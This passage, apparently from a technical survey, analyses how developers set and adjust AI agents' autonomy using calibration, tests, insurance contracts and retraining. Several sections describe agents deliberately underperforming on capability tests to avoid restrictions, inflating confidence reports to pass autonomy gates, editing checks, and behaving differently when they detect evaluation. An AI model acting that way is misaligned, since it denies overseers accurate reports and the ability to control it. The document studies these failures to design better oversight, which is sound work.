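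Refitting the map helps only a little. The top group now has 110 successes in 140 tasks, or 79%, so the new map assigns the whole group to level B, and the average rises to 1.3. A separate estimator with no stake in the level is safer, if the developer can find a good one.

### Promotion and demotion

Because a track record keeps growing, the developer can raise or lower an agent's level instead of setting it once. *Soei* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, has five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it. An agent gets a level for one class of task when its test results meet the standard, and loses it automatically when its results on repeated tests or in production get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

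*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also sets autonomy separately for each skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but demotion happens without human approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which an agent must perform well for a minimum period before promotion. Frequent human overrides trigger a review and possibly a demotion.

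All these designs make it easier for an agent to lose a level than to gain one, and the worked example shows why. Wrongly keeping a good agent (*p* = 0.9) at level B loses 3 per task, but leaving an agent at level C after its *p* has fallen to 0.6 loses 6.

Suppose the developer audits level C work and demotes an agent after two failures in ten audited tasks. This rule demotes an agent with a 0.6 success rate about 95% of the time, but it also demotes one with a 0.9 success rate about 26% of the time, so good agents would move back and forth between levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period after each change to reduce this.

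The audit is necessary because promotion removes the reviewer who was keeping the record. Without the audit, the developer would hear only about failures that somebody happened to notice.

#### A model of staged autonomy

Economic theory offers another reason to increase an agent's autonomy in stages. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models an agent that privately knows how much it values being given control, a value related to its capability. In each period *t*, the designer chooses a level of control *q*, which could stand for autonomy, tool access or compute, and recommends how intensively the agent should use it. The agent then decides for itself. The model makes these assumptions:

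- The agent's value, η, starts anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Each period it keeps a share ρ of its previous size and receives a random shock.
- The agent knows η exactly. It can understate η but not overstate it.
- The designer can charge the agent for control.
- Control is worth more to the designer when the agent uses it more. The size of this effect is β.
- The agent has a preferred intensity of use, *ā*, and dislikes departing from it. The strength of this dislike is γ, which must be larger than β².
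- The designer can reward use only up to a limit.

As long as that limit doesn't bind, the best allocation is

*q*ₜ = γ × [ηₜ − (1 − η₁)ρᵗ⁻¹ + β*ā*] / (γ − β²)

The term (1 − η₁)ρᵗ⁻¹ measures how much control the designer holds back because it can't see η. If γ = 1, β = 0.5, *ā* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, and an agent's value happens to stay at 0.6, a designer who could see η would give the agent 0.93 units of control in every period. Under the rule, the agent gets 0.40 in the first period, 0.51 in the second, 0.71 in the fifth and 0.86 in the tenth.

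The amount held back shrinks by the same proportion each period, and it is zero for an agent that starts with the highest possible value. The path need not always rise, since η can fall. If the designer's rewards are too weak to get the agent to use its control fully, there is a further reduction, which need not fade. With a limit of 0.3 on the reward for use, the agent in the example would get 0.80 in the tenth period instead of 0.86.

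The designer in the example holds control back from agents that claim a low value, so that agents with a high value won't pose as low-value ones to pay less. This distortion fades over time because an agent's starting value predicts its current one less and less well. The designer learns nothing from the agent's results, so this is not a theory of earned trust.

A developer who doesn't charge its agent has no such reason to hold back. The agent in the model is also never wrong about itself. The model therefore fits a company that sells access to suppliers of agents better than it fits a developer setting levels for its own agent. The case for promoting agents on their record depends on the sampling arithmetic, not on this model.

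### Tests that an agent may want to fail

An agent can overstate its ability in a report, but it can't easily score above its ability on a test, though it can score below it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry, in which agents can conceal capabilities but can't counterfeit them. Passing a hard test therefore proves that an agent has the ability, but an agent that fails may have it too.

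In the main example, an agent's action is a number, such as an amount of money to spend. The right amount for each task is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it but the developer doesn't. The agent wants to spend *b* more than the right amount, but can't spend more than its capability, *c*. It takes a test before deployment, and the developer caps its spending based on the score.

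If the developer knew *b*, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − *b* and *c*. For example, with a bias of 0.4, a cap of 0.6 binds whenever the right amount is above 0.2, and the right amount in those cases averages 0.6.

Whether the test helps depends on how bias and capability go together. Two pairs of agents, with numbers invented here, show the difference:

- Stronger agents are less biased. The weak agent has *c* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4, so its best cap is 0.6. The strong one has *c* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, so its best cap is 0.9. The strong agent gains nothing by scoring lower, and the weak one can't score higher. Caps based on the test work as well as if the developer knew everything.
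- Stronger agents are more biased. The weak agent has *c* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1 and needs no cap below 0.7. The strong one has *c* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, and its best cap is 0.6. If the developer set these caps, the strong agent would score 0.7 on purpose to get the looser one. With equal numbers of each, the developer does best to cap both at 0.7, and the test is useless.

Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that tests achieve everything full knowledge would if the ideal cap never falls as capability rises. They also prove that a single cap for everyone does as well as any test if bias only rises with capability. In mixed cases, the developer should give some agents of middling ability the same cap and loosen it for those that prove themselves very capable.

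This helps with the levels in the worked example, where an agent with a higher *p* deserves more autonomy, so an agent that wants autonomy should try its best. Usage tiers need more care, because a developer who gives weaker agents more time or compute rewards a strong agent for looking weak. The hardest case is a test for dangerous capabilities, where a high score brings tighter restrictions. Bergemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions or unlearning.

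Tian shows that relying more on such a test makes its scores a worse measure of capability. In this second model, the agent dislikes underperforming, but a higher revealed score lowers its chance of deployment. Suppose the test measures performance perfectly, the agent's capability is 0.8, deployment is worth 1 to it, and each extra point of score would cut the chance of deployment by 0.3. The agent then performs at 0.5 if the score always counts, at 0.65 if it counts half the time, and at 0.8 if it never counts.

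#### Hiding ability and overrating it

Tests don't have this problem with an overconfident agent. If its *p* is 0.7 but it believes *p* is 0.85, it still does its best and gets about 70% of the tasks right. Its mistaken belief doesn't affect the score, so the developer can trust its failures as well as its successes.

An agent that hides its ability is harder to spot than an overconfident one. Suppose its *p* is 0.9, but it deliberately gets only 70% of the tasks right and reports 0.7 each time. Its reports match its results, so a developer who checks calibration would find this agent more trustworthy than the honest, overconfident one. A developer can correct for overconfidence by lowering the estimate of the agent's ability to match its record. To uncover hidden ability, the developer has to change the consequences of a low score, or test the agent when nothing depends on the result and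 see whether it does better.

Whether an agent can fake ability depends on the test. An agent can score above its ability if it has seen the answers, can edit the checks, or can retake the test until it gets lucky, and an overconfident agent has a strong reason to ask for retakes.

### Charging operators for failures

A developer who sells an agent, or an insurer that covers its mistakes, deals with the company that operates it, which can pay for failures as the agent can't. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, designs a contract for this case. The insurer charges a toll for each action with side effects, such as issuing a refund, and blocks or escalates actions that would exceed a reserve. Chen lists five ways for an operator to cheat, such as splitting a large refund into small ones or spreading it over several accounts.

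If the insurer treats malformed commands as harmless because nothing happened, the operator pays no toll on them, and a model that often produces them looks safe. This gives the operator an incentive to use an unreliable model. A fee for each malformed command removes that incentive if it is at least the toll the operator avoids minus the value of the business it loses when the command fails.

The other is to declare a reliable model and run a cheaper, less reliable one. The penalty for a false declaration must be at least

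gain from the false declaration / probability of detection

If the false declaration saves $200 in tolls and the insurer has a 0.3 chance of detecting it, the penalty must be at least $667. If the chance is 0.1, the minimum rises to $2,000, and if there is no chance of detection, no penalty is large enough. Chen's main result is that, with such penalties and a few other clauses, an operator can't gain from any of the five kinds of cheating. This assumes that the operator runs one model throughout and that the insurer has some chance of detecting every profitable false declaration.

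The data behind the contract are thin, since they come from simulated refund tasks and include only one unreliable model, Kimi-K2.5. Its commands were malformed in all six runs of a first trial, but only 36% of them were malformed in a larger set of 25 runs. The average toll was about $7,131, roughly five times the actual average loss from a destructive action. Chen assumed that a successful step was worth $1,350 to the operator and that a malformed command cost it $500. The operator would then lose $5,781 per step with a reliable model and $500 with one that always fails, so it would prefer the failing model until the fee reached about $5,282. But an operator facing either loss would do better not to run an agent at all, so the example illustrates the effect of an excessive toll more than the behavior of real operators.

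The contract also relies on operators knowing how reliable their models are. An operator that overrates its model will declare it reliable in good faith, so a penalty for lying won't deter it. Charges based on observed failures still apply, because they depend on results rather than on the operator's beliefs.

How quickly they do so again depends on how often the model fails. A model that garbles 36% of its commands has a 99% chance of garbling at least one of its first ten. A model that causes a serious loss in one task out of 200 has a 61% chance of a clean record after 100 tasks, and in the meantime the insurer would charge the rate for a safe model.

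## Retraining the agent as well as changing the menu

A developer who controls an agent's training can change the agent itself, whereas an insurer has to take an operator's agent as it is and an employer can do little about a worker's opinion of their own ability. Training can make the agent's self-estimates more accurate, change what it gains from success, failure or asking for help, and change what it reports. If this worked perfectly, an agent with a 0.7 chance of success would estimate its chance at 0.7 and choose level B from the original menu. So far, training has improved agents' estimates unevenly, and each round makes the developer's earlier records of the agent less useful.

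### Scoring reports during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more common. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an agent that guesses loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty for the confidence that the model reports with its answer:

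reward = *x* − (*r* − *x*)²

Here *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* is the report. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the agent does best by reporting *p*, which earns an average reward of *p*². An answer with a 0.6 chance earns 0.36 on average and one with a 0.5 chance earns 0.25, so the agent also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The penalty alone would reward deliberate failure. An agent with a 0.6 chance of being right would expect to score −0.24 from an honest attempt, but it could score zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that methods which train only for calibration invite this. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier one, deliberate failure would still score better whenever the agent's best answer had less than about a 0.65 chance of being right, even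 with the reward for correct answers included.

A single use of a proper scoring rule only gives an agent a reason to report what it believes. Using the rule throughout training can also correct a mistaken belief, because reports closer to the agent's real success rate score higher on average and become more common. But training rewards the report, so an agent could learn to report a 0.7 chance of success while still acting as if it were sure.

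Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
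|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it improved both the ranking of answers and the average report. On unfamiliar questions the error was still 0.21, too large for a developer to use the reports uncorrected. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before reporting lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

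These results cover questions and maths problems with a single answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states while it reasons, but the reward still depends on whether one final answer is correct.

### Calibration rewards for agents that take many steps

In a longer task, an agent can take a sensible step and still fail much later. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore trained an agent to predict whether its whole attempt would succeed. The agent, again Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and stated its confidence after each action. It made six attempts at each task during training, and every confidence report received a Brier reward based on the final result of its attempt.

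The untrained agent completed 20% of the tasks and reported an average confidence of 0.475. Hathidara tried four versions of the calibration reward, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 but hardly changed task success.

Much of this came from learning that attempts usually fail. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 0.057 would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

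Ranking also improved, though by less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while an agent trained only to format its reports correctly reached 0.71. Among the tenth of those steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. In the worked example, a task with a 0.49 chance of success should go to a person, and one with a 0.66 chance just qualifies for level B.

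The trained agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent had reported exactly 0.50 at the first step every time. After training, the first-step report reflected some knowledge of the task, but the agent didn't get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This can help in choosing an autonomy level at the start, but deciding when to cut off a run under a usage tier requires telling good attempts from bad ones.

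The result was a little better in TextWorld, a collection of text games, where the trained agent did distinguish good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. That advantage disappeared when Hathidara evaluated the whole run. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved in ALFWorld, with its AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.73, but it gained less than the smaller model. Live tests in a simulated web shop were inconclusive because the agents rarely succeeded. Each version of the reward had only one training run, so small differences between versions mean little.

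#### A right-or-wrong flag

Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, trained models to write database queries over up to six turns. After seeing what a query returned, the model flagged its answer as right or wrong. An ordinary correctness reward gives no credit for admitting an error, and Zhu argues that it even discourages honest flags, because they come with failed attempts. Zhu therefore added a bonus of 0.1 whenever the flag was accurate, during the first two thirds of training.

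After ordinary training, 44% of the answers that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B flagged as wrong were actually right. The bonus cut this to 8% and raised accuracy slightly, from 75.1% to 76.5%. But it barely reduced the model's overconfidence, as the share of wrong answers among those flagged as right fell only from 22.8% to 22.4%.

Zhu's averages imply that the model trained with the bonus flagged only about 2 answers in 100 as wrong, down from about 6 after ordinary training, although 23 or 24 in 100 were wrong. It therefore caught fewer of its own errors. This happened because the bonus is the same for correctly flagging a right answer as for correctly flagging a wrong one, so the model does best by flagging "right" whenever it thinks its chance of being right is above 0.5. But an agent should have its answer reviewed unless that chance is at least 0.8.

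A developer could quadruple the bonus for a correctly flagged failure to 0.4, which would move the switching point to 0.8. The agent would still get 1 for succeeding, so it would have no incentive to fail on purpose.

### Training agents to decline or hand over

A developer can also reward an agent for declining tasks. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.6 for declining. The agent then does best by declining whenever its chance of success is below 0.6, which is the threshold between levels A and B. An overconfident agent would at first attempt tasks with a 0.5 chance of success, but its average reward for those attempts would be 0.5, less than the 0.6 for declining, so training would shift it towards declining them.

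The clearest measurements come from single decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked eight models to predict things like whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, then to act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. Most prompts stated how accurate such predictions usually were. The models switched from handing over to acting at very different accuracies. One switched at about 53%, and two would have handed over most cases even at 100%. Model size didn't predict where a model switched.

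When the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as handing over, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 62% without that statement. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79%, and similar changes raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 65% to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost of acting. The trained model made almost no errors, even on film recommendations, which were not part of its training.

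When the prompt left out the accuracy, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The training had taught it to calculate when to hand over a task, but it still needed another source for its chance of success. The training is still useful for a menu, which works only if agents respond to the stakes.

*HERA* (2026) deals with longer tasks that involve tools, including some tasks that are impossible. It revises the harness, the software around the model that controls how it works, without changing the model itself. For each solvable task, HERA creates a near copy that can't be completed, so an agent that refuses everything fails half of the tests. It then uses failures to change the harness and to create new tasks that target the harness's weaknesses.

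On held-out tasks, the revised harness raised the accuracy of decisions to decline from 61.7% to 83.3%, and completion of the solvable tasks from 68.3% to 76.7%. The same harness improved decisions to decline by an average of 15.3 points in 19 other models. A developer who rents a model and can't retrain it can still revise the harness.

### Training a separate estimator

Damani and colleagues trained the separate classifier in the HotpotQA experiment, a second model of the same size, to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It did about as well as the calibration reward on HotpotQA and worse on other questions. On maths, though, it ranked answers better than the calibration reward, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A probe that needs much less compute, a simple formula fitted to the first model's internal activity, reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA.

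An estimator can also decide when to hand over work that is already under way. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models a small "junior" model that can pass a task to a stronger one. If the choice is between handing over now and finishing, the junior model should hand over when its estimated chance of success is below

*q* − γ/*L* + (remaining steps × κ)/*L*

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over, *L* is the loss from a wrong answer and κ is the cost of each further step. Suppose *q* is 0.9, γ is 3, *L* is 30 and κ is 0.1. With 20 steps left, the threshold is about 0.87, and at the last step it is 0.8. In practice, waiting can be worthwhile because another step may show how the work is going. Shaikh proves that the best rule is still a threshold that depends on the step, if each step's evidence is independent of the others once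 the outcome is given.

Shaikh also proves that errors in the estimate limit how good any such rule can be. If the estimator gives 0.85 at the last step when the true chance is 0.7, the junior model finishes the job and loses 9 on average, whereas handing over would have lost 6. Better calibration therefore helps more than a cleverer rule for handing over.

In a small coding test with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, handing over partway beat checking finished answers at equal cost. Two of Shaikh's three advance predictions held. The test used a fixed threshold instead of the changing one, and the handovers happened while a model was writing a single answer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar method to content moderation, where a second model estimates whether the first is right and sends doubtful cases to people. Neither result shows how well an estimator would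 work for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

### Whether accurate self-estimates are best

Economists have found cases in which an employer prefers a worker whose beliefs are wrong. If the same held for AI agents, training for calibration could go too far.

#### Offsetting a worker's preferences

*Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) studies an employee who makes a decision for an employer after seeing private evidence. The employer and employee agree on how often each situation arises, but the employee may trust the evidence too much or too little. The employer chooses among employees who differ in how much they trust the evidence.

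One of Espitia's numerical examples can be read as a choice of how many hours to spend testing code. The right number is 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the employee sees a clue that is right 80% of the time. The employee dislikes large adjustments, and would choose 3 hours if sure the right number was 0 and 6.3 if sure it was 10. The employer's loss is the squared difference between the hours chosen and the right number.

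| Who decides | Hours after a "0" clue | Hours after a "10" clue | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, without the clue | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Employee who trusts the clue correctly | 3.7 | 5.7 | 20.1 |
| Employee who is certain the clue is right | 3 | 6.3 | 17.9 |

The overconfident employee is better because overconfidence makes up for a reluctance to adjust. In the opposite case, a risk manager takes too few precautions when things seem safe. Suppose a plant's director wants 4 units of precaution on a safe day and 10 on a dangerous one, while the manager wants 0 and 10. With the same clue, the director does best with a manager who treats it as only 68% reliable, because that manager stays more cautious after a reassuring sign.

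Espitia proves that an employee with accurate beliefs is best for the employer only if their expected disagreement is the same whatever the evidence shows. Extreme underconfidence is never useful when the employee's preferences are biased on average, because the employer could instead ignore the evidence and decide alone.

A developer can usually remove the disagreement directly by changing the agent's rewards. In Espitia's model, the employer can also pay for particular choices, but must use its own money, whereas an AI agent's rewards are free. In the testing example, a developer could give a large reward for choosing exactly 2 or 8 hours and nothing for any other choice. An agent with accurate beliefs would then choose 2 after a "0" clue and 8 after a "10" clue, as the developer would with the same clue. The average loss would be 16, lower than with the overconfident employee.

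The overconfidence Espitia studies also differs from the bias of current coding agents. The employee puts too much weight on the evidence but is right on average, while these agents expect to succeed more often than they do.

Overconfidence is easier to justify in an agent whose excessive caution the developer hasn't managed to train away, because it can cancel out that caution. But the agent's inflated estimates would also reach reviewers and other agents and affect usage tiers, and if later training fixed the caution, nothing would offset the overconfidence.

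#### Making a worker look harder

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to prefer a more doubtful worker. Suppose a bug has two possible causes, and fixing the right one is worth 1 to both worker and employer. The worker can find out which it is, but the effort feels like a loss of 0.25, which the employer ignores. A worker who is 80% sure of one cause expects to gain only 0.2 by checking, so doesn't check, while one who is 70% sure expects to gain 0.3 and so checks.

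In the full model, workers also choose what kind of evidence to gather, and their beliefs affect where they look. The best worker is then a little less sure than the employer, but leans the same way. If the employer gives the likelier cause a probability *m*, the ideal worker gives it

√*m* / (√*m* + √(1 − *m*))

An employer at 0.7 should choose a worker at about 0.6, and an employer at 0.9 should choose one at 0.75.

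This depends on the worker bearing a cost that the employer ignores. With an AI agent, the developer pays for the compute, and the agent bears only the compute penalty in its reward. If that penalty equals the developer's cost and the agent shares the developer's payoffs, an agent with accurate beliefs investigates exactly as much as the developer wants. If it investigates too little, the developer can lower the penalty or require the check. Ilinov and colleagues show that rewarding particular choices can work as well as choosing a worker with different beliefs.

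Accurate self-estimates are therefore the better aim for a developer who controls the rewards. If some bias has to remain, their model suggests it should be underconfidence, whereas most experiments have found coding agents to be overconfident.

### Records and tests after retraining

Retraining makes an agent's record out of date, just as a new model does, and a correction fitted to its old reports can do harm. In the earlier log, a report of 0.85 meant a 70% success rate. If training makes the agent well calibrated, 0.85 means 85%, but the old correction still lowers it to 0.70, so the agent gets level B and the developer gets 2.5 per task instead of 4.

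Other warning signs can also stop working after training. Hathidara found that before training, a model's token entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, predicted success better than its stated confidence. After training on recorded runs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in the web shop, but the entropy measure had fallen to 0.40 and 0.43. A monitor that treated low entropy as a sign of success would have ranked failures above successes slightly more often than not.

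A developer who retrains every month may never build a long enough new record on live work. Repeatable test tasks provide a record faster, but it is only reliable if the agent hasn't trained on those tasks. Suppose training on the test tasks raises an agent's score on them to 90%, but it still succeeds on only 70% of other work. The agent would get level C when it should have level B.

If the developer uses the held-out tasks to choose between retrained versions, it needs to test the chosen version again on tasks that played no part in the choice, even if it kept those first tasks out of training. Suppose ten versions each have a true success rate of 70%, and the developer tests each on the same 50 held-out tasks. By luck alone, the highest of the ten scores will be about 80% on average.

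The held-out tasks should also include unfamiliar kinds of work. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on new HotpotQA questions and 0.21 on other datasets, so testing it only on HotpotQA would have made its reports look much more reliable than they were.

### Autonomy as a reward in the same training run

An agent inflates its reports if it benefits from passing a gate, and training can create that benefit by accident. This would happen if a developer used Damani and colleagues' reward but put a gate at 0.8. An agent that reports less than 0.8 works under review, so the developer can still score its report, but the agent gets no point for success. An agent with a 0.5 chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.25 if it reports honestly and +0.16 if it reports 0.8. Every agent with more than about a 0.28 chance of success would do best by reporting at least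 0.8.

The solution is to give the point for success whether or not the agent passes the gate. The report then affects only the Brier penalty, so the agent again maximizes its expected reward by reporting honestly. The reward should therefore have separate terms, with a task reward that depends on the work and a calibration reward that depends on the report. The agent should get no reward for permission to act alone.

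The gain from inflating reports can return through the choice of training data or versions. If the developer keeps the version that finishes the most work without review, a version that inflates its reports has an advantage. The developer can check for inflation by comparing reports on held-out tasks with the gate on and off, although an agent that can tell the two settings apart might pass this test while still inflating its reports in normal use.

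### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the menu | The size of the overestimate; an agent that responds to rewards and keeps the same beliefs | Agents with the same belief but different ability; overestimates that push beliefs to certainty |
| Correct the reports | A log of reports and outcomes from the same agent, prompt and kind of work | Reports that don't rank tasks; an agent that learns which reports earn autonomy; any retraining |
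| Retrain the agent | Control of training; many tasks with checkable outcomes; new tasks for testing | Work unlike the training tasks; differences the agent can't detect; rewards that depend on passing a gate |

Correcting the reports is usually the easiest place to start, since the developer needs a log anyway. Retraining is most useful when the overestimate varies widely between models, because no single correction to a menu will fit them all. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested had average accuracies between 75% and 80%, but their choices implied that they expected accuracies ranging from 76% to 97%.

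Agents X and Y from the hidden-overestimate example both believe their success rate is 0.85, but X succeeds 85% of the time and Y only 55%. A corrected menu gives both of them level B, for an average of 1 per task. Suppose calibration training leaves X's belief unchanged and lowers Y's to just under 0.8. With the original payoffs, X then chooses level C and Y chooses level B, and the average is 1.75. Correcting Y's belief completely would raise the average only to 2, because most of the damage came from Y's unreviewed failures.

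Training has to narrow the difference between the agents' errors to achieve this. If it lowered both beliefs by 10 points, both agents would choose level B and the developer would be back at 1 per task. Part of the improvement in Hathidara's experiment was this kind of general fall in confidence.

If X and Y are separate agents, a developer with a record for each can get the same result as retraining by correcting their reports separately. Retraining has a clearer advantage if X and Y are two kinds of task that one agent does, and the developer can't tell them apart. The agent may be able to detect a difference between them, and a calibration reward teaches it to use that difference in its reports. If it can't detect one, the best it can learn is to report 0.70 on everything, and every task will go to level B.

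Retraining can also make a corrected menu possible again. GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated itself by 35 points before starting work, and rewards can enforce the threshold for level C only if the overestimate is below 20 points. Training that removed a little more than 15 points would be enough, provided the remaining overestimate was about the same on every task. The developer would then have to measure what remained on new tasks before setting the rewards.
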